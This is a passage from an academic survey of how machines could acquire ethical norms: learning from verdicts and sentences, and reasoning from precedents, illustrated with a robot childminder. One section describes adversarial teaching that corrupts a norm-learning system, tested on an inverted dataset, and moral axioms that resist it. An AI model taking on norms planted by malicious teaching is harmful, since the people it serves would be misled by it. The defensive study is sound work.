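But a readable rule may still be unjustified. The rival rule about the tetanus injection is as easy to read as the one MedEthEx learned, and fits the same evidence. Dyoub and colleagues accept that ethicists should approve automatically generated rules by consensus. On this view, a rule's authority comes from the people who approve it. This is sensible for a principle with three conditions, but it would be much less convincing for a knowledge base of five hundred learned rules, because reviewers would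 have to notice conflicts between rules that each look reasonable.

The uncertainty is also manageable in a domain as small as MedEthEx's, where someone can check all 18 versions. In a larger domain, a robot that proves its actions permissible, as Bringsjord and colleagues require, would reason from premises that nobody has fully checked.

### Learning from what people do and say

Learning from judged cases requires someone to judge them. A care robot in a family home is unlikely to have an ethicist available, but it can watch the family and listen to them. In *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, Vasanth Sarathy, Matthias Scheutz and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to learn norms from such evidence. They give each norm a range that shows how strongly the evidence supports it. Their data came from questionnaires about which actions belong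 in which settings.

*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) applies the same kind of evidence-weighting to ordinary sentences. The program it describes records a behaviour's status in a given context separately from how often people do it. "You should not steal" is evidence about the status of stealing, while "people sometimes steal" is evidence about its frequency. Sarathy's later definition of a norm combines the two by requiring that enough people follow an instruction and also demand it of each other. Olson and Forbus object that cheating is common although nearly everyone condemns it, so a learner should not expect conduct and approval to match.

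Both teams use Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence that lets a reasoner leave part of its belief unassigned. Olson and Forbus's program assigns 0.9 of its belief to the status a sentence expresses and leaves 0.1 unassigned, because no speaker is completely trustworthy. To combine two sentences, it multiplies each part of one by each part of the other, discards the products of contradictory parts, and scales the remaining products to add up to 1.

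In their example, a bus driver says that you may eat on the bus and a friend says that you should not. The relevant products are:

    optional:        0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
    impermissible:   0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
    unassigned:      0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01
    contradictory:   0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 (discarded)

Dividing the first three by their total, 0.19, gives about 47% for each status and 5% unassigned. If a second friend also says that you should not eat on the bus, "impermissible" rises to about 91% and "optional" falls to about 8%. The program adopts a belief once the midpoint of its range reaches 90%, so it now adopts "impermissible". A stranger then says that you should eat on the bus, and a sign says that you can. This leaves the evidence for "optional" and "impermissible" tied at just under 48% each.

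This arithmetic shows how divided the evidence is, which a bare rule would hide. But because every speaker's word has a weight of 0.9, the two friends outvoted the driver, who presumably knows the bus company's policy. A single sentence also puts the midpoint at 95%, so the program accepts the first thing anyone tells it. Olson and Forbus keep a record of each piece of evidence, so a designer could give some speakers or kinds of evidence more weight, but somebody would have to decide how much each speaker's word should count, which is another normative question.

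Olson and Forbus tested the program on 100 sentences that expressed norms, half of them instructions and half reports of what people do, and 135 that did not. It recognised all 100 and mistakenly found a norm in four of the others. It then correctly answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. Olson and Forbus point out that they were testing only whether what the program learned matched the sentences, not whether the norms are desirable.

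### From what people do to what they ought to do

David Hume observed that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson raise this objection against machine learning in *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021). They argue that an AI system which derives its values purely from people's conduct or preferences tries to infer an "ought" from an "is". If most drivers in a city speed past schools, a car that learns from them will do the same, even though their conduct is no reason to think speeding there is right.

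Olson and Forbus's separation of status from frequency helps with the drivers, because the car would also learn from people saying that one should slow down near a school. But it does not fully answer the objection, since what people say one ought to do is also a fact about people, and in some communities most people have endorsed terrible norms.

For many norms this matters less. Talking in a particular library is rude largely because the people who use it expect silence, so evidence about their expectations is evidence about the norm itself. A robot that learns from a family to knock before entering a bedroom makes no philosophical mistake, though it still assumes that it should respect the family's reasonable wishes. House rules like this are also the ones that have no written text to translate.

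Learning from verdicts is also less exposed to the objection. MedEthEx starts from judgements about what a doctor ought to do rather than records of what doctors do. But the data show only that certain ethicists made those judgements. Concluding that the doctor ought to try again requires the further premise that their judgements are reliable. Rawls's conditions on judges and judgements are an attempt to support that premise, so it matters whether a system's trainers satisfy them.

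Kim, Hooker and Donaldson propose a hybrid in which ethical principles come from philosophical argument and observation supplies the facts needed to apply them. One of their principles requires that an agent's reasons for an action be consistent with the assumption that everyone with the same reasons acts the same way. Suppose an autonomous ambulance plans to use its siren on a routine trip to save time. The plan fails this test if other drivers would stop making way once every ambulance did the same. The system can learn from data how drivers behave, but it does not derive the principle from that data, so the hybrid avoids Hume's problem. However, someone must still choose and encode the principles, and philosophers have disagreed about them for centuries.

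### Moral axioms against malicious teaching

A system that accepts whatever people tell it is also easy to corrupt. Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, tried to prevent this by adding five norms that teaching cannot override. Four prohibit harming an agent, hindering someone's freedom, hindering access to resources, and unfairness. The fifth is a duty to help.

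The system applies these axioms using its knowledge base, which records that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent is a way of harming it. Since harming is prohibited, so is every particular way of harming, and the system concludes that kicking a dog is prohibited. If people then tell it a thousand times that kicking dogs is good, its conclusion will not change. Where the axioms imply nothing, the system still relies on the evidence.

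To test this, Olson and Forbus collected descriptions of bad behaviour from psychological studies of how people distinguish moral rules from conventions. They reversed the evaluations to create an "Inverted World", where teachers praise hitting people and eating with one's fingers. They trained the system on this world with and without the axioms, then asked it about 34 moral norms and 75 conventions. A system that resists corruption should reject the false moral teaching but accept the odd conventions, since eating with your fingers isn't wrong in a place where everyone does it.

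| | Without axioms | With axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral norms judged correctly | 0 of 34 | 28 of 34 |
| of which based on prohibitions | 0 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| of which based on the duty to help | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Local conventions learned | 75 of 75 | 74 of 75 |

The difference between prohibitions and duties comes from the logic. A ban on harming covers every specific way of harming, but a duty to help does not imply a duty to help in every specific way. The system therefore can't infer that it should share its lunch, and it accepts a teacher's statement that sharing is wrong. Olson and Forbus suggest replacing the duty to help with more specific duties, such as donating once a year. That would require writing many more axioms by hand, which learning was supposed to avoid.

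The test also favours the axioms somewhat. Where the psychological studies disagreed on whether a norm was moral or conventional, Olson and Forbus chose the label that agreed with their axioms. They also added missing concepts to the knowledge base by hand when an axiom needed them. The result shows that a few axioms can protect a learner from bad teaching in cases that the knowledge base describes well, but the test did not measure how often a robot would meet cases that the knowledge base describes badly.

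According to the axioms, a surgeon who cuts a patient both harms an agent and helps one. Olson and Forbus think this contradiction is useful because it reveals a real dilemma, and suggest that the system could compare degrees of harm. Most patients would not see a dilemma in a routine operation, so the comparison would have to work reliably before such a system was used in a hospital.

The only convention the system failed to learn was that pupils should talk back to their teachers. The knowledge base linked talking back to harm, so the axiom stopped the system from learning it. If some schools do want their pupils to argue, a teacher there could not correct the system by explaining this, because it treats her explanation exactly as it treats a malicious one. Someone would have to find the faulty link in the knowledge base and change it by hand.

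## Precedent as a way to build norms one decision at a time

MedEthEx learned from four verdicts and inferred the answers to the other fourteen versions of its dilemma, so a bias in the learner determined what a doctor should do about a refused tetanus injection. A common-law court would leave that question open until somebody brought the case, because it decides only the dispute before it and gives a reason for its decision. Horty (2025) describes earlier decisions as constraining later courts while still letting them respond creatively to new situations.

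*Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (Canavotto and Horty, 2022) proposes that machines could acquire norms in the same way. People decide particular situations, and each decision becomes a precedent, a judged case with a reason that later decisions must respect. Nobody has to write general rules in advance or rely on a learning program to infer them.

Canavotto and Horty call the approach a hybrid. Precedents come from experience, as training data does, but anyone can read them and see what they imply.

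### Piecemeal, distributed and responsive

The University of Maryland's announcement of a talk on the proposal, *Ilaria Canavotto / Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (2023), describes a way of building norms that is "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances". John Horty had used the same phrase about courts in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015). Each of these three properties addresses a difficulty with hand-written axioms.

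The norms grow one decision at a time, so a hospital could start using a care robot with a handful of precedents, provided that the robot asks someone whenever those precedents don't settle what to do.

Precedent lets many people contribute to a system of norms without a central team designing the whole. Judges in different towns build up the common law without meeting, and nurses on different shifts could build up a robot's norms in the same way. The nurses would still need a common list of relevant features, just as the coders of the Australian Copyright Act needed common atoms. But they wouldn't have to agree on a set of rules, because a program can show each of them what the earlier decisions already require.

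Finally, precedent allows norms to fit particular circumstances, because the person deciding is looking at an actual situation. A council that bans vehicles from its park can wait to decide whether the ban covers electric toy cars until a child brings one.

### Factors in HYPO and CATO

The method describes a situation by its factors, which are features that always count for one particular side of the question. For example, if a company sues a competitor for misusing a trade secret, the company's security measures count in its favour, and the fact that it told outsiders the secret counts for the competitor.

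*Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) traces this way of reasoning to two programs, HYPO and CATO. Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland developed HYPO in the 1980s to argue about trade secrets. It used dimensions that vary by degree, such as the number of outsiders who had learned the secret. CATO, which Vincent Aleven and Ashley built in the 1990s to teach law students, replaced dimensions with factors that are either present or absent.

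In this style of argument, one side cites an earlier case that ended the way it wants and shares some favourable factors with the new one. The other side replies by pointing to a difference, such as the absence of a factor that supported the earlier outcome or the presence of an additional factor against that outcome. Both sides may have good arguments, so a robot also needs to know which decisions the earlier cases still permit. John Horty's work on precedent provides a way to determine this.

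### The reason model

In Horty's reason model, a precedent consists of a situation, an outcome and a reason. The situation is the set of factors present. The reason is a subset of those factors, all favouring the outcome, that the decision-maker considered sufficient to outweigh all the opposing factors. A case base is the set of precedents decided so far.

Each decision ranks its stated reason above the opposing factors present. By Liu and colleagues' definition, if a court decides for one side because of reason X, then every set of factors for that side that includes X outranks every set of opposing factors present in the case. A case base is inconsistent if it ranks some set A above a set B and also B above A. A new decision is allowed if adding it keeps the case base consistent.

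One example concerns trade secrets. In the first case, the defendant obtained the secret by deceiving the plaintiff, who had taken security measures. In the defendant's favour, the information was also available elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed the secret to outsiders. The court decided for the plaintiff because of the deception. In the second case, the defendant bribed an employee, and the same two factors counted in the defendant's favour. The court decided for the defendant because of the disclosure.

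The case base now ranks deception above disclosure and disclosure above bribery. If a third defendant also used deception, and the only factor in their favour is that the information was available elsewhere, the court must decide for the plaintiff. But if a defendant used bribery and could have reverse-engineered the product, the court can decide either way, because neither precedent involved reverse engineering.

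Liu and colleagues also claim that the case base excludes a decision for a defendant who used both deception and bribery if the court's reason is that the product could be reverse-engineered, but under their own definitions it doesn't. They probably meant to use the factor that the information was available elsewhere, in which case the decision would contradict the deception case.

Under these definitions, a precedent settles a new situation if its stated reason is present there and the situation has no opposing factor that the precedent lacked. The opposite decision would have to rest on opposing factors that already rank below that reason under the precedent. If no precedent meets both conditions, either outcome is possible, given a suitable reason.

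A program can run this test by comparing sets of factors once for each precedent. In the worst case, this takes far less computation than using classical logic to decide what follows from rules like the curtain rule.

### A robot childminder and a snack

Canavotto and Horty suggest a robot childminder as one application. The following example is invented. Two parents have agreed to respect each other's decisions, and their child asks the robot for a snack. Two factors favour the snack: the child has finished their homework, and a friend is visiting. Two count against it: dinner is soon, and the child has already eaten dessert.

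These four factors can combine in 16 ways. Seven combinations create no conflict, because at most one side has any factors. The other nine have factors on both sides, and at first the robot has no precedent for any of them.

On Monday, the child has finished their homework, but dinner is soon. The robot asks one of the parents, who allows the snack because the homework is done. The robot records this decision:

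    situation: {homework, dinner}
    reason:    {homework}
    outcome:   allow

This ranks {homework} above {dinner}. It also ranks {homework, friend} above {dinner}, because adding a factor in favour of the snack can't weaken the case for it.

On Tuesday, the facts are the same except that a friend is visiting. The only reason to refuse would be dinner, so refusing would rank {dinner} above {homework} and contradict Monday's decision. The robot must allow the snack and doesn't need to ask. Monday's decision has settled two of the nine situations.

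On Wednesday, the homework is done and dinner is soon, but the child has also eaten dessert. Dessert played no part in Monday's decision, so the question is open and the robot asks the other parent. She could allow the snack because of the homework or refuse it because of the dessert. She could not refuse it because of dinner alone, since that would again rank {dinner} above {homework}.

She refuses because of the dessert. This ranks {dessert} above {homework}, so it settles Wednesday's situation and also the one in which the child has finished their homework and eaten dessert but dinner is hours away. The two decisions have now settled four of the nine situations:

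| | Dinner soon | Dessert eaten | Dinner soon and dessert eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework done | Allow (decided on Monday) | Refuse (follows from Wednesday) | Refuse (decided on Wednesday) |
| Friend visiting | Open | Open | Open |
| Homework done and friend visiting | Allow (follows from Monday) | Open | Open |

A friend is visiting in all five open situations, and neither parent has yet said how much this counts. Suppose the next request comes when a friend is visiting, dinner is soon, the child has eaten dessert and the homework isn't done. If a parent allows the snack because of the friend, that decision settles all five situations.

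If the parent refuses because of the dessert, the decision settles only two comparisons. Dessert outranks the homework and it outranks the friend, but the decision leaves open whether it outranks both together. A parent who would refuse a snack when only one of those reasons applies might well allow one when the child has finished their homework and has a friend over.

The parents' decisions help set the norm as well as provide evidence of it, because parents have the authority to make rules about snacks in their own home. So Hume's objection to learning norms from conduct is weak here.

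### How a refusal narrows an earlier rule

Lawyers often describe a precedent as introducing a rule. On this view, Monday's decision introduces the rule that a child who has finished their homework may have a snack. Wednesday's refusal narrows that rule by adding "unless they have already eaten dessert". The refusal is an example of distinguishing, which means declining to follow a precedent because the new situation has a relevant feature that the old one lacked.

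The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, drawing on work by A. W. B. Simpson, argued that precedents constrain later courts even though those courts can always add exceptions. In his account, a later court may change a precedent's rule only by narrowing it, and the narrowed rule must still support the outcome of the case that introduced the original rule and of any later case that relied on it.

The dessert exception meets both conditions, because it only narrows the rule, and the child hadn't eaten dessert on Monday. An exception for times when dinner is soon would also narrow the rule, but it would make Monday's snack wrong. Replacing the rule with "a child may have a snack when a friend is visiting" would not narrow it, because the new rule would allow snacks to children who haven't done their homework.

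Under the reason model, Wednesday's parent also couldn't refuse because of dinner, although the model doesn't refer to rules. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, John Horty proves that two apparently different accounts of precedent, one based on modifying rules and the other on ranking reasons, are equivalent. He argues that we should see courts as creating a shared ranking of reasons. The ranking is also more convenient for the robot's designer, because nobody has to find and rewrite an old rule when a new exception turns up.

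This also gives some protection against the trap of update and adjust, in which each correction to a machine's norms causes a new violation elsewhere. A parent can't accidentally reverse Monday's decision on Wednesday, because the program would report a contradiction. This check doesn't help if Monday's decision was a mistake. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) points out that Horty's models also can't handle precedents that already conflict.

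### What stated reasons add

Horty also describes a more cautious alternative, the result model, which does not use the decision-maker's stated reason and instead treats all the factors that favour the outcome as necessary. Liu and colleagues present it as a special case of the reason model, in which every decision cites all the factors in its favour.

Suppose Tuesday's request had come first. The child has finished their homework, a friend is visiting and dinner is soon, and the parent allows the snack because of the homework. Under the reason model, the robot must also allow the snack when no friend is visiting, because {homework} outranks {dinner}. Under the result model, the robot would have to ask, because the friend's visit might have affected the parent's decision.

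In MedEthEx's cancer case, the verdict was to try again with a patient who risked both harm and the loss of a benefit. The patient in the tetanus injection case risks only harm, so a stated reason for the cancer verdict could also have helped there by showing whether harm alone justifies trying again.

If we treat harm and lost benefit as simple factors, the answer depends on the reason the ethicists gave. If they cited only the harm, the reason model requires the doctor to try again with the tetanus patient too. If they cited both the harm and the lost benefit, the question stays open.

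The disadvantage is that people can commit themselves to more than they intend. The parent who decided on Wednesday knew that dinner was soon, but cited only the dessert as her reason. The robot will now refuse a snack at 3 p.m. to a child who had dessert with lunch, even if the homework is done. If she had cited both dinner and dessert, she would have settled only Wednesday's situation.

Before the parent confirms a proposed reason, a program could reduce this risk by listing the other situations that the reason would settle. This is easy with four factors, but with many more the program would have to choose a few examples, and the choice could matter. The result model is safer where people give their reasons carelessly or where a designer has only a record of past outcomes.

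The two models differ more as the number of factors grows. With ten possible factors on each side, 1,046,529 situations have at least one factor on each side. If a decision-maker decides a situation with five factors on each side and cites one factor as the reason, the decision settles 15,872 situations under the reason model (about 1.5% of the total) and 992 under the result model (less than 0.1%).

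Even under the reason model, a new robot would therefore have many open questions. The percentages make this look harder than it would be, because most combinations of twenty factors would never arise in one home and a few would arise constantly. The more often familiar situations recur, the sooner the robot could stop asking, but only a trial in real homes could measure how often they do.

### From precedents to action

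Precedents can supply the ranking of rules that defeasible deontic logic needs as an input. An engineer could write one rule for each factor in the snack example:

    s1: Homework ⇒[P] Snack
    s2: Friend ⇒[P] Snack
    s3: DinnerSoon ⇒[O] ¬Snack
    s4: DessertEaten ⇒[O] ¬Snack

Monday's decision adds the ranking s1 > s3, and Wednesday's adds s4 > s1. With these rankings, the reasoner reaches the same verdicts as the reason model in the four settled situations and no verdict in the other five. A snack is weakly permitted in those five because nothing prohibits it. The designer must therefore tell the robot to ask a parent in those situations rather than treat the lack of a verdict as permission.

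This simple translation doesn't work for every case base. Suppose a parent also refuses a snack to a child whose only favourable factor is a visiting friend, because the child has eaten dessert. The engineer adds s4 > s2. If the homework is done as well, the reasoner will refuse the snack because s4 defeats s1 and s2 separately, but the reason model leaves that situation open. To match the reason model, the engineer would have to add a rule for homework and a friend together, with no ranking against s4.

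A case base also has to connect to a robot's movements. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* describes an arrangement that might work for this. A world model, which is a learned model of how the robot's surroundings change, predicts the effect of an action. The prediction helps supply the facts for a set of legal rules, which constrain the motion planner to stop the robot before it does anything illegal. The paper also treats robot law as an iterative process with no end point. Its rules are written in defeasible deontic logic and don't come from precedents, but a designer could use a case base to supply some of them.

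A precedent also gives the robot an explanation that people can check. When the child asks why there was no snack, the robot can cite Wednesday's decision and the reason for it, and add that no new factor favours the child. A parent can dispute this by pointing to a factor the robot missed or by deciding that the precedent was wrong.

Researchers already use precedents to justify the output of opaque programs. Ciabattoni and colleagues report that a working group at the 2023 seminar discussed a method for classifiers, which are programs that assign cases to categories. The method treats a classifier's training data as a set of precedents. After the classifier gives an answer, the method looks for precedents that support it. This can show that the answer was reasonable, but not how the classifier reached it. The childminder's explanation is better in this respect because the cited precedent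 determined the robot's answer.

Liu and colleagues provide part of the theory for such comparisons. They show that a case base is consistent exactly when some classifier reproduces its decisions and never changes an answer because factors in favour of it are added or factors against it are removed. A neural network that allowed Monday's snack but refused Tuesday's would break this rule, since the only change was an added factor in favour of allowing the snack.

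### Ripple-down rules

Builders of expert systems developed a similar way to acquire knowledge independently of the common law. Paul Compton and colleagues in Australia developed ripple-down rules around 1990, after working on an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests. They had noticed that specialists are poor at explaining how they reach conclusions in general but good at justifying a conclusion in a particular case, especially against an alternative.

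The method starts with a rule and the case that prompted it. When the system gives a wrong answer, the expert supplies the right one and picks a feature that distinguishes the new case from the old one. The system then adds a new rule as an exception to the one that gave the wrong answer. It uses the exception only when the original rule applies, and the original rule stays unchanged.

Applied to the snacks, the method might produce this:

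    if homework: allow
        except if dessert: refuse

The parent couldn't base the exception on dinner, because dinner was also soon on Monday. A new exception therefore can't change the answer in the case that prompted the old rule. This closely resembles Raz's condition that a narrowed rule must still support the original outcome.

Ripple-down rules and the reason model differ mainly in situations that nobody has considered. If the homework is done, a friend is visiting and the child has eaten dessert, the ripple-down rules refuse the snack, while the reason model leaves the question open. The rules also allow a snack when the child has finished their homework but has a fever, until someone notices the mistake and adds an exception. If fever is a factor against snacks, this is a new situation under the reason model, so the robot asks first.

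Asking first is safer, but it interrupts people more often. Ripple-down rules suit work in which an expert reviews the output anyway. Pathologists at a Sydney hospital used them to build PEIRS, a system that commented on laboratory results and grew to about two thousand rules. PEIRS is good evidence that specialists can add knowledge case by case over a long period. It is weaker evidence for robots, because a pathologist can correct a comment before a doctor reads it, but nobody can correct a movement the robot has already made.

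Ripple-down rules have a clear advantage over the reason model in that their features don't always have to favour the same side. A visiting friend could count in favour of a snack in one rule and against it in another, for instance if the friend has a severe food allergy. In the reason model, someone would have to add the allergy as a separate factor.

### Weights, and cases for language models

*Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) also starts from judged cases, but gives each reason a numerical weight. In the simplest version, an action is obligatory if the reasons for it outweigh the reasons against it, forbidden if they weigh less, and optional if the two are equal in weight. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions, searches for weights that reproduce the known verdicts.

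The weights then determine an answer in new cases, including those the verdicts leave open. After Monday's and Wednesday's decisions, homework must weigh more than dinner, and dinner and dessert together must weigh more than homework. Neither decision involves a visiting friend, so a weight of 1 or 10 for the friend would fit them equally well. The algorithm's choice of weight would determine whether a child with a friend over gets a snack before dinner, which a parent could decide in a few seconds.

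Alcaraz and colleagues allow a circumstance to increase a reason's weight, reduce it or cancel it, so they can represent some things that plain factors can't. In Dancy's example, discovering that a borrowed book was stolen cancels the reason to return it. A case base of factors would have to treat the theft as a reason against returning the book, which would leave the original reason in place.

Researchers have also tried giving precedents to language models. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares two ways of guiding a model. In one, which it calls Constitutional AI, the model receives general principles such as justice and fairness and applies its own understanding of them. In the other, the model receives a set of cases that illustrate just and fair decisions, looks for a pattern in them, and applies the pattern to the new case. The paper compares the second method to a lawyer who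 knows what the words of a statute mean but reads the case law to see how courts have used them.

According to the paper, using cases should make the results more predictable because the people who chose the cases know what they contain. This is plausible, and a language model can work with ordinary descriptions of cases, so nobody has to prepare a list of factors. But the model may find a different pattern in the cases from the one its designers had in mind. The reason model can prove that the precedents require a particular answer, whereas a language model's answer comes with no such proof. A designer could combine the two by having a language model identify the factors in a situation and a separate program check the precedents, but the check would depend on the factors the model reports.

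### The AXAIS project

The Vienna-based project *Acquiring and explaining norms for AI systems* (AXAIS) is developing the precedent approach further. Agata Ciabattoni of TU Wien leads it with Cristinel Mateis of the Austrian Institute of Technology and John Horty. According to WWTF, the project runs from December 2024 to November 2028 and has €594,956 in funding.

The AXAIS project has two ways of acquiring norms. The first is to translate large norm codes automatically into symbolic form, and WWTF's German summary gives road-traffic codes as an example. *WWTF-Funding for project AXAIS*, from the Vienna Center for Logic and Algorithms (VCLA), describes the second as acquiring complex norms from simple decisions, as lawyers do when they reason from cases. A care robot could use a translated code for data protection and precedents for the household's habits.

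Mateis is also one of the researchers who translated the Australian telecommunications code with language models. Horner and colleagues' work is therefore directly relevant to the translation half of the project, whether or not AXAIS funded it. The precedent half has no comparable published experiment. As of October 2026, neither AXAIS nor anyone else appears to have published a field test of a robot guided by precedents.

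The case for the method therefore rests on proofs and small examples. The proofs show what follows from a set of decisions, but not whether busy parents or nurses would give reasons they still accept a month later. A field test could record how often the robot has to ask, whether it asks less over time, and how often people object to an answer their earlier decisions required.

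## Whether describing cases brings the bottleneck back

The robot childminder needed only a few decisions from the parents because someone had already reduced each afternoon to four factors: homework, dinner, dessert and visiting friends. That person had to think of the factors, decide which of them count in favour of a snack, and give the robot a way to tell whether each is present. A critic can object that this only moves the bottleneck, because somebody still has to supply the factors even though the parents write no rules.

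### What factors cost compared with rules

Listing the factors is the task most like writing rules, but a short list can describe many situations. CATO, a program that taught law students to argue about trade secrets, has thirteen factors for each side (Bench-Capon, 2021, *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*). These can combine into about 67 million situations with at least one factor on each side, and nobody has to write a rule for any of them. Many later researchers have reused the list, so the effort of compiling it is spread over many projects.

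A missing factor is more dangerous than an undecided conflict, because the reason model cannot detect it. If nobody listed fever, the robot cannot distinguish a feverish child who has finished their homework just before dinner from the child on Monday, so it has a valid proof that it must allow the snack. Precedent makes the robot ask about combinations of listed factors that nobody has weighed, but it does no better than hand-written rules when a factor is missing from the list. The omission is easier to repair than it would be in hand-written rules, though, because a designer can add fever to the list without rewriting anything, provided the child was healthy in the earlier cases.

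Deciding which side a factor favours usually takes one quick judgement, and the designer doesn't have to say how much the factor counts. For some factors, though, the side is harder to decide. The snack example treated finished homework as a reason for a snack. Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, suggest that many parents expect homework and wouldn't reward it, but might refuse a treat if it weren't done. Finished homework then only removes a reason against the treat. The side can also vary with the question and the person. Ciabattoni and colleagues report that a working group at the 2023 seminar modelled reasons in this way, so the same feature can count for an action when one person performs it, and against it or not at all when another does. A designer who needs that flexibility has many more judgements to make.

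Someone has to decide which factors are present in each new situation. CATO came with written conditions for each factor, but they leave room for judgement. The factor "security measures" favours the company that owns the trade secret, and "no security measures" favours its competitor. If the company took some precautions but not enough to count in its favour, neither factor applies, and someone has to decide what is enough.

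Bench-Capon warns readers not to rely in court on his own analysis of some twenty cases into factors. Mistakes are easy to make in such an analysis. His table records the case *Arco* as a win for the plaintiff but lists three factors for the defendant and none for the plaintiff. Either the recorded outcome is wrong or the list is incomplete, since under the reason model a court can't decide for a side that no factor favors.

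Rules have the same problem, since whoever encodes the park ban must decide what counts as a vehicle. Both approaches require someone to recognise features, but precedent saves the work of combining them into conditions, exceptions and rankings. That saving is probably worthwhile, because the copyright coders still wrote different rules after agreeing on a vocabulary.

### Engineering ethics transcribed by hand

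Describing cases takes more work if the description has to stay close to the facts. Bruce McLaren's SIROCCO, described in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (2003), used cases from the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers. The board applies a code of ethics with very general provisions, such as the duty to put public safety first. Its published opinions explain which provisions apply to which facts.

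In one of these cases, tenants sue the owner of their building over its defects. The owner's lawyer hires an engineer, who finds structural faults that threaten the tenants' safety. The lawsuit doesn't mention these faults. The lawyer tells the engineer to keep them confidential, and he does. The board decided that the engineer had acted unethically.

SIROCCO could not process this story in English, so people transcribed each case into a formal language. They listed the events in time order, using fixed types of actor, object and action, and marked the event that raised the ethical question. For a new case, the program first searched for old cases with similar events, then compared the most promising ones in more detail. It used the board's reasoning in those cases to suggest which provisions and past decisions might matter, but it did not decide whether the engineer had behaved ethically.

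McLaren compared SIROCCO's suggestions with the provisions and cases the board had cited. SIROCCO did better than the other methods he tried, including two programs that searched the full text of the opinions. Its suggestions still often differed from the board's, and the text-search programs needed no transcription. Careful descriptions improved retrieval in this test, but a hospital couldn't judge from the result whether the improvement would be worth the labour. A current language model would also be much harder to outperform than the text-search programs of 2003.

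CATO and SIROCCO require the difficult judgement at different stages. A transcriber for SIROCCO has to record that the engineer found a fault, told the lawyer and stayed silent, which takes time but leaves little to dispute. A CATO-style factor such as "concealed a danger to the public" is much quicker to record, but anyone who records it has already decided much of the ethical question.

### Settling factors with precedents

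A disputed factor can itself be decided as a smaller case. The parents could decide in particular situations whether dinner is soon, and give reasons, instead of defining "dinner soon" in advance. *Reasoning with Hierarchies of Open-Textured Predicates* (Canavotto and Horty, 2023) develops this reply. Van Woerkom (2023) proposes another version of Horty's theory in which a program can reason from precedents in several steps.

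In Canavotto and Horty's hierarchies, base-level factors are concepts that everyone agrees how to apply. Abstract factors depend on those below them, and people may disagree about whether they apply. In their example, two parents, Jack and Jo, decide when their children may have ice cream. Folding clothes or making the bed counts towards having tidied the room, and throwing toys on the floor counts against it. A child who tidied their room has behaved at home. Being inattentive in class or interrupting the teacher counts towards having misbehaved at school, and handing in homework counts against it.

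One day Emma asks Jo for ice cream. She has folded her clothes and handed in her homework, but has also thrown toys on the floor and been inattentive in class. Jo decides that folding the clothes was enough to make the room tidy, and that being inattentive was enough to count as misbehaving at school. She allows the ice cream because Emma behaved at home. Her decision contains three rankings:

    {folded clothes}  >  {threw toys}
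    {inattentive}     >  {handed in homework}
    {behaved at home} >  {misbehaved at school}

Max then asks Jack for ice cream. Max has made his bed but interrupted his teacher, so his case shares no facts with Emma's. He has still behaved at home and misbehaved at school, and Jo has already ranked the first above the second, so Jack must allow the ice cream.

Without the middle levels, Jo's decision would only rank folding clothes above throwing toys and being inattentive. It would not cover beds or interruptions, and Jack could refuse. Under Jo's rankings, 25 combinations of the six facts amount to good behaviour at home and bad behaviour at school. Her decision settles all 25 with the middle levels and only 8 without them.

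A hierarchy can also represent homework the way Canavotto and Horty think parents see it. Suppose Emma had folded her clothes, handed in her homework and been inattentive, and Jo had allowed the ice cream after finding that the homework made up for the inattention. Max folds his clothes and is inattentive but hands in no homework. Under the hierarchy, Jack may refuse him ice cream, because Max misbehaved at school and Emma didn't. The standard reason model, which lacks the middle levels, would force Jack to agree, because it ranks folding clothes above being inattentive whether or not there was any homework. Canavotto and Horty call factors like homework enablers and leave a general definition of them to future work.

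### "Dinner soon", the clock and the oven

The same method can break down one factor from the snack example, whether dinner is soon, into facts that a robot can observe. Suppose the family usually eats at 6:30. Dinner is more likely to be soon if it is less than an hour before that time or if the oven is on, and less likely if the parent who cooks is out. The robot can read the clock, check whether a networked oven is on, and see who is at home.

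At 5:45 one afternoon, a child with unfinished homework has a friend over and asks for a snack. The cook is out and the oven is off. If dinner is soon, the robot faces a conflict between the friend's visit and dinner that no precedent settles. If dinner isn't soon, the friend's visit is the only factor and the robot can allow the snack. The robot asks the other parent whether dinner is soon. The parent says no because the cook is out, and this decision ranks {cook out} above {usual hour}.

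A week later the situation is the same except that the oven is on. The parent says dinner is soon and gives the oven as the reason. This answer ranks {oven on} above {cook out}, so the robot won't have to ask about this combination again.

These answers are quick to give, and they would also help with other questions, such as whether there is time to go to the playground. But because of the second answer, the robot must conclude that dinner is soon if someone bakes a cake at three o'clock while the cook is out. The oven is on, and the parent has already decided that this outweighs the only opposing fact. The parent could have prevented this mistake by citing both the oven and the hour as the reason, or the designer could have done so by listing cakes as a factor.

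One factor has now become three, each favouring one side, and someone had to choose the one-hour limit and decide that the oven matters. Describing cases therefore still takes work, but the hierarchy moves the choices towards facts that are easier to agree on and check, and lets people make the harder judgements when a real situation calls for them. The household can stop adding levels wherever it no longer disagrees. It would need another level if a new sort of disagreement arose, perhaps about whether the oven counts as on when it is only keeping a plate warm.

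### Who decides what goes in the middle

Lawyers already divide many cases into issues, the separate points that a side has to prove. In American trade secrets law, for example, the owner must show that the information was a trade secret and that the competitor misappropriated it. Bench-Capon argues that this division lets a court use part of an old decision even if the rest concerned something else.

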